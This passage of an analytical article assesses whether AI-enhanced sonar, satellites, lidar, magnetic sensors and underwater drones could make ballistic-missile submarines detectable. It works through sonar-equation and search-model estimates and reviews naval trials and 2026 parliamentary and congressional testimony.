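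- DT, the detection threshold, is how strong the signal must be, relative to the remaining noise, before the system reports a contact. A lower threshold picks up fainter submarines but also produces more false alarms.
- SE, the signal excess, is what is left over. At zero, the sonar detects the submarine about half the time.

Navies keep the real values secret, so this example uses round numbers. A submarine emits 120 decibels into a background of 70. The array gain is 20 and the threshold is −10, which means the software can detect a signal ten times weaker than the noise that remains. The sonar can then tolerate a transmission loss of 80 decibels. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 log₁₀(*r*), where *r* is the distance in metres, so a loss of 80 decibels corresponds to a range of 10 kilometres. If better software lowers the threshold by 6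 decibels, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 86, which doubles the range to 20 kilometres and quadruples the area covered.

AI mainly lowers the detection threshold, by learning what a submarine sounds like and recognising it in fainter recordings. It can also raise the array gain somewhat, for example by cancelling the noise of a passing freighter. It cannot make an enemy's submarine louder or the sea quieter. Without AI, a gain of 6 decibels requires about four times as many hydrophones or, with a simple processor that only measures how much sound energy arrives, about sixteen times as much listening time.

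Software cannot lower the threshold indefinitely, because a recording contains limited information about its source. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Stefanick (2025) reviewed attempts to apply neural networks to sonar and found that the best systems combine them with ocean physics and older signal processing. Given enough training data, these systems can beat conventional classifiers at particular tasks, but they still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Nobody has published a thorough test of how well they perform as sea conditions change. There may also be very few recordings of a new class of enemy SSBN to train them on.

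Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*), examined the technologies most often described as threats to SSBNs. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and he calls the improvement evolutionary. He thinks a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. For a seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, made order-of-magnitude estimates for quantum sensors, AI, satellites, advanced acoustic sensors and lasers. He argues that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors fail because they do not address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future.

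Sanchez's case against the other technologies is stronger than his forecast about AI, because rough estimates can rule out a sensor that falls short by a factor of a thousand. The forecast relies on the results algorithms have achieved in the unclassified literature. Navies may have better algorithms, and the writers who worry about AI expect future systems to do much more than today's. Those systems would also be limited by the information in a faint recording, but the published work does not show how close current software comes to that limit.

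In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Jones and Victor accept that the AI revolution is real but argue that, for now, the laws of physics leave the seas far from transparent. This is a weaker claim than Sanchez's, which covers decades.

### How much the sea itself varies

The doubling of range assumes that sound spreads spherically. In shallow water, or in a deep layer that traps sound, it may spread mostly horizontally. The loss can then grow as slowly as 10 log₁₀(*r*), in which case 6 decibels would multiply the range by four. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so the sound travels both ways, and under spherical spreading the same gain lengthens the range by only about 40 per cent.

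Sea conditions can easily outweigh a gain of this size. East of Hainan, where China bases its SSBNs, researchers found that transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction. Under spherical spreading, that would change the range by a factor of ten to thirty. According to Stefanick, background noise in the deep central South China Sea can differ a hundredfold between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian SSBNs patrol, noise has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases, enough to cut a sonar's range by about two-thirds. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, modelled how climate change affects underwater sound and concluded that warming will affect how well submarines can hide.

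A submarine's speed also affects how far away it can be detected. Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away two American systems would detect a submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between the Japanese islands of Okinawa and Miyako. The systems are an array towed by a ship and SOSUS, a long array on the seabed. Broadband detection uses a submarine's overall noise, and narrowband detection the steady tones of its machinery.

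| Sensor | Method | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed array | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| SOSUS | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| SOSUS | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

An SSBN on patrol has little reason to hurry, so the column for slow submarines applies. Detection ranges against the quietest boats may be even shorter. In 2009, two SSBNs, HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic.

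### Covering an ocean

Stefanick puts the area open to American SSBNs at tens of millions of square kilometres. A sensor with a range of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so if the area is 30 million square kilometres, covering it would take about 95,000 sensors. If AI doubled the range to 20 kilometres, about 24,000 would be enough. If each sensor cost $1 million, the total cost would fall from $95 billion to $24 billion. The tenfold cut in hardware costs that Pimpale forecasts would reduce it to $2.4 billion, which a major navy could afford.

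That calculation favours the hunter in several ways. Circles must overlap to cover an area completely, which adds about a fifth to both totals. The assumed starting range of 10 kilometres may be far too long for a very quiet submarine, and at 2 kilometres the number of sensors rises to 2.4 million. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter would cancel the software's contribution. The calculation also treats detection as certain inside the circle, ignores false alarms, and leaves out the power, repairs and cables or radio links that a sensor in mid-ocean would need. The submarines' owner could watch the network being installed and would have years to jam, cut or avoid it.

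A navy could also search with a small number of moving hunters, as Stefanick has modelled. In his example, ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese SSBNs in 3 million square kilometres of defended waters. Each SSBN stays in its own region of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans know the boundaries and send two submarines to each region. The attack submarines travel at 10 kilometres an hour and detect any SSBN within 10 kilometres, so each one sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide. Stefanick assumes that they get no false alarms and that nobody tries to stop them.

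If the SSBNs stayed still, the hunters would cover everything in 63 days and find all five. A moving SSBN may wander into water that a hunter has already checked, so the search becomes a matter of chance. The probability of finding a given boat by time *t* is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 63 days of the exhaustive search. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent. After about 180 days, the chance of having found a given boat reaches 95 per cent, and the chance of having found all five is 77 per cent.

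Doubling the detection range in this model halves *T* and raises the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days from about 10 to about 45 per cent, which is still much too low for a disarming strike. The model also counts a submarine as found after a single detection, but an attacker would need to keep tracking each one until it had found all five.

Each day that an attack submarine spends hunting an SSBN in a defended sea, the defender's seabed sensors may detect it. If the sensors would detect the attack submarine at twice the rate at which it would detect the SSBN, the defender has a two-in-three chance of making the first detection. Adding sensors improves those odds, and the defender can install and repair them close to its own ports. An SSBN that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower over the sensors.

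### False alarms and lost tracks

Searching a large sea means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. A network that made a million such decisions an hour, with a one-in-a-million chance of error on each, would falsely report a submarine about 24 times a day.

How much false contacts slow a search depends on how long each one takes to investigate. A hunter that meets one every ten hours of searching and needs an hour to dismiss it loses about a tenth of its time. If it meets one every hour, the search takes twice as long as it would with no false contacts. AI could help a good deal by dismissing false contacts faster and by comparing more reports than human operators could handle.

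Tracking tolerates less error. The software has to link contacts into a path that a submarine could have followed, and random false contacts sometimes form a convincing path too. Stefanick cites theoretical work from the 1980s showing that a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power if false alarms exceed a certain density, which depends on the system. No algorithm can compensate for noise in the environment or for what the target chooses to do. More powerful AI would therefore not be enough if the sensors were poor.

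Gaps between contacts also make tracking harder. One hour after its last detection, a submarine that can move at 10 kilometres an hour may be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres, about what one sensor in the earlier example covers. After a day, the area has grown to 181,000 square kilometres, which would take about 576 such sensors to cover.

Software can detect submarines better if it combines the raw recordings from many sensors before deciding whether one is present, because a signal too faint for any single sensor may show up in the combined data. But raw recordings need far more bandwidth than short contact reports, and underwater wireless links carry little data, so an attacker would generally need seabed cables rather than scattered drones to use this method.

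### Radar, lasers and magnetism

A submarine also disturbs the water, reflects light and distorts the Earth's magnetic field. People who expect AI to expose SSBNs give these signs so much attention because quieting doesn't remove them and some can be detected from aircraft or satellites. Pimpale's scheme, for instance, uses satellites to find submarines and drones to follow them.

| Method | What it detects | Depth or range limit | Weather and other limits |
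|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite radar | Traces of the submarine's wake on the surface | Works best on fast, shallow boats; very weak signal from slow, deep ones | Works at night and through cloud; strong wind and ships' wakes obscure the trace |
| Lidar | Laser light reflected from the hull | About 200 m deep today; Chinese researchers aim for 500 m | Cloud blocks it; murky water shortens its reach |
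| Magnetic | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | Unaffected by cloud; natural magnetic variation and decoys can mislead it |
| Electric | Currents that flow between different metals on the hull | Tens of metres | Natural electrical noise |
| Gravity | Tiny changes in the pull of gravity | No better than magnetic sensors | Sand ridges on the seabed can look similar |

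Radar measures the roughness of the sea surface, not what lies beneath it. A submarine can change that roughness when its turbulent wake, or the underwater waves it creates, reach the surface some way behind it. American and Soviet scientists studied this from the 1970s and found that deep currents and the shape of the seabed could show up in radar images. Two Chinese researchers, Liu and Jin, simulated a submarine's wake and found that radar could detect it in the right conditions. The chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. That ratio is usually higher for satellites than for aircraft.

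Radar satellites might therefore detect an SSBN moving quickly to its patrol area. Stefanick found no evidence that they could reliably detect a slow, deep SSBN with few false alarms. AI might find fainter traces in the images, but a more sensitive detector also picks up more of the other things that roughen the sea. A navy could jam the satellites or send them false echoes, although false echoes require knowing a satellite's exact position.

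Lidar, which fires laser pulses and times the reflections, can reach below the surface, but light fades quickly in water. If clear seawater absorbs or scatters about 3 per cent of the light in each metre, a submarine 100 metres deeper returns a signal more than 400 times weaker, because the light has to travel down and back. More powerful lasers therefore add little depth.

Stefanick worked out how much laser power a lidar satellite would need to find submarines. By one published model, each pulse must carry at least one joule to get a usable signal back from the ocean, and at about five joules it approaches the limit for eye safety. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 kilometres a second and might need to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses. That means about 2,000 pulses a second, or 2 kilowatts of laser light, compared with around 10 kilowatts for the least powerful laser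 weapons. A single beam would scan only a thin line beneath the satellite, so sweeping a strip 10 kilometres wide in lines 100 metres apart would take a hundred beams and 200 kilowatts. Even then, the satellite could miss a submarine that was between the lines and heading the same way as the satellite.

Clouds block the laser, and over the Taiwan Strait they cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky. If clouds hid a submarine for a day, a tracking system would have to start searching for it again. Cheaper satellites would make it easier to provide enough power and beams, but they would not solve the problems of clouds or light absorption.

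Magnetic sensors work through both air and water, but the distortion a submarine causes in the Earth's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. At 6 kilometres, the signal is 216 times weaker than at one kilometre. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of individual atoms to measure magnetic fields very precisely, could detect submarines at that range. Covering 30 million square kilometres would still take about 265,000 of these sensors, more than with the 10-kilometre sonar. For a satellite 400 kilometres up, the signal would be 64 million times weaker than at one kilometre.

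A more sensitive magnetic sensor also picks up more natural magnetic noise and is easier to fool with a decoy. Quantum sensors reduce the instrument's own noise, but most of the difficulty comes from the sea and the Earth. Gravity sensors face a more basic problem because a submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it hardly alters the pull of gravity.

### Following submarines with drones

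Underwater drones avoid many of these limits because they carry ordinary sensors close to the submarine. Breaking Defense (2024), a defence news outlet, described how small, cheap drones could fill an area with sensors and wait until an algorithm flagged something of interest, and said AI and quantum sensors might make the drones harder to evade. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that mobile, active sensors are already making submarines more vulnerable, since most older sensors stayed in one place.

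The hard part of tracking a missile submarine with a drone is staying with it. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that an American drone called Proteus, using a hydrogen-oxygen power system, could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or 560 kilometres at 19. That is twelve days at the slower speed and little more than one day at the faster, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines would take a drone further but make it easy to hear. A nuclear reactor would give it enough endurance, but one quiet enough for the job would push the drone towards the size and cost of an attack submarine.

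Passive sonar also gives only the direction of a sound, so a single follower must manoeuvre more nimbly than its target to work out the distance. Several drones could find the distance by combining their bearings, but they would have to signal to one another, and the submarine might hear the signals.

No drone lasts a whole patrol, so the attacker would need drones to take over from one another. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal covertly over at most 10 kilometres, which he considers generous. To always have a replacement within reach, the attacker would need one drone in every 100 square kilometres, or about 100,000 across a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres. Better sensors would not reduce this number, because it depends on how far the drones can signal.

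His figure depends on the drones signalling only underwater. A drone that released a buoy could call for a replacement by satellite, so the replacements could be much further apart. But a Proteus 500 kilometres away would take more than a day to arrive at its higher speed and would have almost no energy left. At its lower speed it would take more than two days, and the first drone would have to keep trailing the submarine until it arrived. The buoy might also alert the submarine that it was being followed. Longer-lasting drones would ease these problems. Of the methods Pimpale proposes, trailing seems the one that cheaper engineering would help most.

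An attacker willing to be discovered could use drones with active sonar, which works however quiet the submarine is. The submarine would hear the pulses from much further away than the drone could detect the echo, and would usually steer clear. If a drone did get close, the submarine's own navy could drive it off. The attacker would then also lose the surprise that Pimpale's peacetime attack depends on.

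### The case that the oceans will become transparent

The best-known argument that SSBNs will no longer be able to hide comes from *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Australian National University. It looked ahead to the 2050s, when the submarines that navies are now building will be in service. Bradbury and colleagues asked which broad fields bear on the detection of submarines, such as drones, underwater communication and the ability to combine many technologies into a "dense, adaptive sensing mesh". They did not try to predict particular inventions, because they think nobody can do that more than about a decade ahead.

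The team held a workshop in May 2019 and set out these issues in Intelfuze, software that intelligence analysts use when evidence is thin and experts disagree. Each issue had two or more possible outcomes, which started out equally likely. The team then judged how strongly one issue would affect another. For example, they thought it likely, meaning about 75 per cent, that good enough underwater communication would lead to drones good enough for the mesh. The software combined these judgements and the uncertainty about each.

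Bradbury and colleagues found that the oceans are at least likely, and by some measures very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. Progress in hiding submarines lowered the probability only from very likely to likely. They also concluded that geographic choke points would lose importance and that the task of keeping SSBNs hidden "may be insuperable".

The study's strength is that it looks further ahead than Stefanick, who covers about 20 years. A survey of known sensors also cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. The study's estimate, however, summarises what its participants believed. The software makes their reasoning consistent, but it does not test whether drones could communicate well enough or calculate how many the mesh would need. The estimate also depends heavily on how the experts link the issues. If transparency required three independent developments, each with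 a 75 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 42 per cent.

Bradbury and colleagues also define transparency more loosely than a disarming strike requires. They call an ocean transparent if people can sense it finely enough to detect large, unusual objects such as submarines, even if they can't follow a whole fleet at once. They describe the ocean as "vast, homogeneous and static" relative to a submarine. That is reasonable when comparing a hull with the whole Pacific, but it is hard to reconcile with the measurements off Hainan, where a small change in direction altered the loss of sound by a factor of a hundred or more.

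The same Australian research project had published the opposite conclusion a year earlier. The naval historian Norman Friedman argued in 2019 that SSBNs would probably become less vulnerable, because better knowledge of the oceans would help their crews find places to hide.

### Who gains more from the same technology

Most technologies that would help an attacker would also help a defender, and Stefanick argues that they will help the defender sooner and at lower cost. Sensors, drones and mines are much easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean. A defender can use active sonar freely in its own waters, whereas an intruding submarine that does so reveals its position. A seabed sensor that records the same place for years also provides far better training data for a neural network than a drone passing through once.

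A Russian design bureau has presented a large decoy drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres, far enough to cross much of the Barents Sea. Nobody outside Russia knows whether it works reliably. Such decoys are more convincing in shallow water, where the higher frequencies that would distinguish them from a real submarine fade before reaching a distant listener.

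The argument is strongest for countries that keep their SSBNs close to home. It also assumes that technology advances at a similar pace on both sides, an assumption that theorists of a large AI lead reject. A country behind in AI could still keep up if its advantages in geography and logistics outweighed its deficit in software, but nobody has measured that trade-off.

### Why some fleets are more exposed than others

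American missile submarines (SSBNs) leave port directly into the Atlantic and Pacific, and Stefanick judges them extremely hard to detect. They can use an area about ten times larger than the waters where Russian or Chinese SSBNs operate, so the same search would take about ten times as long. A government would need an ocean-scale surveillance system to threaten them. The United States therefore does not need to use ships and aircraft to guard its SSBNs at sea, although it does escort them out of port.

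Russian and Chinese SSBNs are more vulnerable near their bases, which are close to US allies. Norway operates sensors in the Norwegian Sea, and Finland, now a NATO member, has territory within 200 kilometres of Russia's northern submarine bases. Chinese boats heading for the open Pacific from the Yellow or East China Sea have to pass Japan's islands, for instance through the Miyako Strait. Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* recommends concentrating unmanned sensors at such choke points and in an opponent's home waters, where a detection network can be far smaller than an ocean-wide one. The ranges that the Chinese researchers calculated suggest that even a 250-kilometre strait would need many sensors.

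Both countries can keep their SSBNs in bastions instead. Stefanick puts Russia's bastions at about 3 million square kilometres, in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. China has a similar area, in parts of the South and East China Seas, the Yellow Sea and the Bohai Gulf. These waters are small enough to search, but the hunters would be within reach of shore-based aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. The Yellow Sea is nowhere deeper than 140 metres, so neither an SSBN nor an attack submarine looking for it can hide in deep water. The attack submarine may have to move fast near the surface, leaving a wake that radar on a Chinese aircraft could detect.

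Clark and Walton, analysts at the Hudson Institute, argue in *Fighting into the Bastions* (2023) that long-range active sonar will force American submarines to rely on jamming and deception instead of silence. The United States also had only 50 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Stefanick's example uses ten against each country, or two-fifths of that fleet, at a time when commanders would also want those submarines to sink an invasion force or protect aircraft carriers.

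Better tracking of a few boats as they leave port is a greater danger to Russia and China than an AI that could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, because a hunter that picks up its target near port does not have to search for it. American attack submarines followed Soviet SSBNs this way during the Cold War, when they were much quieter than the Soviet boats. Newer Russian submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones, and Chinese designers are closing the gap.

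Britain and France also send their SSBNs into the open ocean, but they have too few boats at sea to get the protection the American fleet gets from its larger numbers.

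## Trials, fielded sensors and naval testimony on submarine detection

Estimates of how many sensors it would take to search an ocean rely on assumed detection ranges, because navies keep the real ones secret. A good trial could measure them, but nobody has published a trial of AI against a quiet SSBN in deep water. The public evidence consists of company demonstrations, university experiments, research claims from China, and testimony from people who hunt submarines or used to serve in them.

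Much of the testimony comes from two hearings in early 2026. On February 10, at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026), British MPs questioned John Aitken, a retired Royal Navy commodore; Peter Roberts, a defence specialist at the University of Exeter; and Brett Phaneuf, whose companies build underwater drones. On March 2, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing titled *Part of Your World* (2026). Its witnesses included Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US Navy's submarine forces, and Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, who runs its Office of Naval Intelligence.

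### An AI sonar at RIMPAC

In July 2026, the US Navy tried out SensorMAX, an AI system that helps helicopter crews recognise submarines by their sound, at RIMPAC (Rim of the Pacific), a large multinational naval exercise around Hawaii. According to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which float in the sea and radio back the sounds they pick up, and SensorMAX analysed the sounds to help the crews identify targets. A crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as with older equipment. When operators on the ground identified a new sound, they labelled it, retrained the software in under five minutes and sent the update to the helicopter in flight.

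Doubling the number of sonobuoys doubles the area that a crew can listen to. If sound spreads spherically, software could achieve the same by lowering the detection threshold by 3 decibels. Either change would help a crew that already knew roughly where to look, but would help little in a search of the open ocean. Even if each sonobuoy could hear an SSBN 10 kilometres away, which is optimistic for a quiet one, eight would cover about 2,500 square kilometres, or 1/12,000 of a patrol area of 30 million square kilometres.

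Retraining matters because a sonar classifier can become outdated. Military Aerospace's *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* explains that a vessel's acoustic signature varies with the state of the sea, the vessel itself and the sensor. But operators can only retrain the software on a sound that someone has already recorded and identified. Against SSBNs, retraining would be most useful near a port, because a hunter that recorded a boat as it left could send its signature to every aircraft in the area within minutes.

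Lockheed Martin says the exercise "proves" that helicopters with this software detect and track threats faster than traditional methods. Its announcement gives no detection range, false-alarm rate or comparison with a crew using the older equipment, and does not identify the target.

The only performance figure comes from an earlier trial. *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Fabey's article for the defence publisher Janes, reports a Lockheed engineer as saying that the company had hoped to cut five minutes from the initial detection of a standard training target and had cut seven and a half. He did not say how long detection had taken before, so the improvement could be large, if it had taken ten minutes, or small, if it had taken two hours. An SSBN moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers 1.25 kilometres in seven and a half minutes, so the saving would matter most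 to a helicopter about to drop a torpedo.

The engineer said the Navy then asked the company to try again at RIMPAC on "the real thing", which suggests a real submarine. Its type, speed and depth are not public. The ocean off Hawaii is deep, like an SSBN's patrol area, but the task was less realistic than the setting. An exercise puts hunters and submarine in the same limited area, whereas an attacker looking for an SSBN on patrol might have to start with no idea where it was.

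Lockheed paid for at least some of the development and has a growing interest in the market. On July 6, 2026, a month before it publicised the trial, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Ultra Maritime, which makes sonar and sonobuoys, for $3.45 billion. The trial may have gone as well as the company says, but it chose which figures to release.

### Learning from merchant ships

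University researchers rarely have access to recordings of submarines, so they usually train sonar classifiers on public collections such as ShipsEar and DeepShip, which contain recordings of ferries, tugs, cargo ships and other surface vessels. These ships are much louder than an SSBN on patrol, and the microphones were generally close to them. The experiments therefore leave out faint signals, on which Stefanick found that neural networks perform worst.

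A high score in such an experiment can also result from how the researchers divided their data. They often cut each recording into short clips. If clips from the same recording end up in both the training and test sets, the software can do well by recognising that particular ship or the background noise of that harbour. A test on ships and waters absent from the training data is harder and closer to what a navy would need.

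Even a properly measured test score would overstate how reliable a classifier's alarms would be in a search, because SSBNs are so rare. Suppose a classifier flags 99 per cent of submarines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. If half the recordings in an experiment are of submarines, 99 per cent of its alarms will be right. At sea, where perhaps one contact in 10,000 is an SSBN, only about one alarm in a hundred will be right.

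Navies have much better data. Roberts told the Defence Committee that Britain's library of ocean sounds was probably the best in the world and was shared with certain allies. Sonar operators use it to learn what a given sea normally sounds like, so that they notice anything unusual. The US Navy has more recordings than its analysts can study, but Brookes said that much of its older information was never consistently labelled or stored where a machine could use it. He called progress on this "a little bit slow going". People have to do a lot of work to prepare the data before AI can speed up the analysis.

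The US Navy has nonetheless begun using such software. Seif told the commission that more than a dozen American submarines carry AI algorithms that act as a kind of copilot for their crews. Aitken said the software would likely tell an operator that one contact is probably a merchant ship and can wait, while another is unfamiliar and deserves attention. This would save operators time and might help them notice an SSBN whose sound had reached the sonar, but it would not bring a distant SSBN within range.

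### China's claims and its sensor network

Chinese media have made bolder claims for AI in submarine hunting. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) mentions 2025 reports that Chinese researchers had developed a system that evaluates sonobuoy data along with water temperature and salinity. The approach is sensible because temperature and salinity affect how sound bends, and software that accounted for them could place sonobuoys better. The claim covers the system's inputs but not how often it finds submarines at sea.

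*China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), written testimony to the US-China commission, cites a report on a study published in a Chinese journal in April 2025. Researchers tested a drone-mounted quantum magnetometer meant to detect the magnetic ripples a submarine makes as it passes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, says the method would need a huge network of sensors in places such as the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea.

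Magnetic detection by drone works better in shallow water because the submarine cannot dive far below the drone. If a drone flies 100 metres above the sea and a submarine is 100 metres down, they are at least 200 metres apart. If the submarine dives to 300 metres, that minimum distance doubles and the magnetic signal becomes eight times weaker. The drone must also fly almost directly overhead, which is much harder in an ocean than in a strait. Horowitz told the commission that quantum sensing would take at least 10 to 15 years to produce useful results, barring a breakthrough he was unaware of.

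These sensors would form part of Transparent Ocean, a larger Chinese programme that Horowitz describes as having five layers. Cables would connect observatories and listening arrays on the seabed. Relay buoys would pass on the data by satellite, mobile phone network or underwater sound. Ships and aircraft would add observations, and so would satellites. AI would combine everything in what Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain".

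Accounts differ on how much of this works. *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (Brookes, 2026) describes, mostly in the present tense, a "Blue Ocean Information Network" of seabed arrays, buoys and drones that gathers data on temperature, salinity and currents to improve sonar. Horowitz says the wider system is still in research and prototyping, from the sensors to the algorithms that would join them. Both could be right if the instruments that measure the water are further along than those that find submarines. Brookes also suspects that China's surveys for deep-sea mining serve a military purpose, since they record how sound travels and identify good places for sensors.

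Better measurements of the sea would also help Chinese SSBN crews hide. The network covers waters near China, so it threatens the American attack submarines that operate there. American SSBNs, which matter more for retaliation, can stay in the open ocean. If the network worked, its main effect on nuclear retaliation would probably be to protect China's own SSBNs from pursuers.

According to Brookes, Chinese military academics worry that American surveillance is very likely to detect China's submarines as they leave port. Longer-range missiles such as the JL-3 reduce this problem because SSBNs carrying them can stay in defended waters.

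### Large underwater drones

Horowitz compares the size and range of large drones from China, the United States and Australia, including Orca, the largest American programme, and Australia's Ghost Shark. China has two designs, each about 40 metres long, and was testing both in the South China Sea in autumn 2025. Dividing each drone's stated range by an SSBN's assumed speed of 10 kilometres an hour gives a rough idea of how long it could follow the submarine.

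| Drone | Length | Stated range | Time following an SSBN at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's largest designs | 40 m | 18,500 km | 77 days |
| Orca | 26 m | 12,000 km | 50 days |
| Ghost Shark | 12 m | 1,600 km | 7 days |

On these figures, the Chinese drones could stay with a submarine for most of a patrol, whereas Proteus, the American drone that the Dalian researchers studied, would last about twelve days. The calculation is very generous to the drones because it leaves out the journey to the submarine and the energy needed for sonar and computing. To travel so far without a reactor, a drone would almost certainly need a diesel engine, which it would have to run near the surface. Horowitz says it is unclear whether the drones perform in the water as they do on paper. He lists their missions as surveillance, laying mines and launching torpedoes or smaller drones, and does not include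 following an SSBN.

Phaneuf told the Defence Committee that the United States was about to cancel its Orca programme and that Boeing, the main contractor, had quit because it was losing so much money on a fixed-price contract. Phaneuf's firm is a competitor and claims to be the world's largest producer of drones in this class, although it has built fewer than ten. Horowitz's statement, dated 17 days later, still lists Orca and does not mention a cancellation.

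Seif told the commission that the Navy was working on a family of underwater drones, the largest of them meant to carry mines and other payloads. But he said the Navy would not deploy fully autonomous drones at scale until it was confident that they would do what was expected. A drone underwater has no GPS and cannot stay in continuous contact with its operators.

Britain's Atlantic Bastion plan would use uncrewed vessels and sensors, alongside crewed ships, against Russian submarines heading into the North Atlantic. Despite its name, it is not a refuge for SSBNs. Roberts said it had not yet reached the experimental stage. Aitken liked the concept but warned that it relied on several unproven technologies and that Russian submarines might go around it through the Arctic. Phaneuf thought it would take five or six years to become real.

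All three raised the same practical limits. A drone's size determines the size of its battery, which has to power its movement, sonar, computer and messages home. AI can reduce the number of messages by analysing sound on board, but the analysis also uses energy. Phaneuf added that systems at sea often break.

Drones may not need to cross an ocean to threaten an SSBN. Mike Studeman, a retired rear admiral who ran the Office of Naval Intelligence before Brookes, told the commission that merchant ships could drop sensors along shipping routes and that agents could use commercial drones near American bases. He was listing possibilities, not reporting things that China had done. A sensor outside a base could detect an SSBN as it left, without a search. He therefore wants the United States to record the normal sounds of its ports so that it can recognise something new.

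### Chokepoints and the open ocean

Seif expects China's network to have a limited effect. He told the commission that its strategic implication was possibly "a narrowing of the stealth margin" in particular chokepoints and operating areas, not "perfect undersea transparency." He thought cheap sensors might produce "fleeting detections" of American submarines in the near term, and called this manageable.

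Brief detections are a nuisance to an attack submarine on a secret mission, and in wartime they might get it destroyed. They are much less useful for a disarming strike, which requires tracking every SSBN continuously. Roberts similarly told the Defence Committee that a navy that finds a submarine may have lost it again an hour later.

Horowitz told the commission that he doubted the ocean would become truly transparent, because it is hard to get information from underwater sensors to someone who can act on it in time. But, like Seif, he saw danger in the confined waters between China's coast and the chain of islands from Japan to the Philippines. He thought China was likely to make progress there within a few years, partly because it is willing to install many sensors first and work out how to use them later. Brookes went further, writing that by 2040 China's undersea forces might credibly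 challenge American maritime dominance in the region.

The British witnesses spoke more directly about SSBNs. Aitken had taken part in exercises against Britain's Vanguard-class boats, using a modern submarine with excellent sonar, and found them "disappointingly quiet". His is the closest public account to a trial against a real SSBN. It is an anecdote, without dates or results, from a former submariner who is proud of the service, and it predates whatever AI navies have now. Still, he knew far more about how these submarines operate than a Russian captain would.

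One MP asked whether AI could make it almost impossible for a submarine to avoid detection. Roberts replied that this would take billions of sensors, at every depth, all in instant communication. A billion sensors at a single depth, spread over the world's 360 million square kilometres of ocean, would each need to cover a radius of about 340 metres. If they were spread over ten depths, the radius would be about a kilometre, the low end of the detection ranges that Chinese researchers calculated for a towed array against a slow submarine. Roberts's figure is therefore defensible for the very quietest boats, but it assumes that the hunter must watch every ocean. Covering only the waters open to American SSBNs would take 2.4 million sensors with a range of 2 kilometres, which is still far more than any existing network has.

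Two further points from the British hearing favour the hider. Aitken said a warming Atlantic would shorten detection ranges. Phaneuf said the best recent uses he had seen for advanced software were in designing quieter submarines and other underwater equipment. The gains were a few percentage points at best, but he thought they mattered because water is already so hard to see through.

Asked where he would put a single dollar among the Navy's newer undersea technologies, Seif chose sensors for searching wide areas, because the Pacific is vast and the number of enemy submarines is growing. The United States has been building such sensors since the early Cold War and has allies along China's coast. If its submarine commander still puts that need first, the Navy probably cannot track every submarine it wants to.

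### Who gains from which story

Secrecy hides the best evidence for and against the ability to track SSBNs. A navy that had learned to follow its rival's SSBNs would have good reason to keep quiet, because the rival would otherwise change its routes, quieten its boats or keep them in port. The rival might not know it was being followed, and if it found out, it would not want to announce that its retaliation had become unreliable. The absence of reported successes is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. When an MP asked whether the West could find Chinese submarines, Phaneuf said it could "to some degree" and added that he had to be careful.

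Seif said that more than 20 American submarines were at sea that day, "all unlocated". He was in a good position to know whether any of them had noticed a pursuer, but a submarine might not notice a quiet one. He would also have had to say much the same in public whatever he believed, because deterrence depends on other governments thinking the submarines are safe.

Officials who ask for money have the opposite incentive. Seif wanted support for a new class of attack submarine, and Brookes wanted more analysts and better software. Both therefore had reason to present China as a growing threat while insisting that the United States was still ahead. Both did so, and they may have been right. Contractors that sell sensors benefit from saying that submarines are easier to find, while those that build submarines benefit from saying that they are hard to find. Aitken works for Thales, which makes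 sonar for British submarines.

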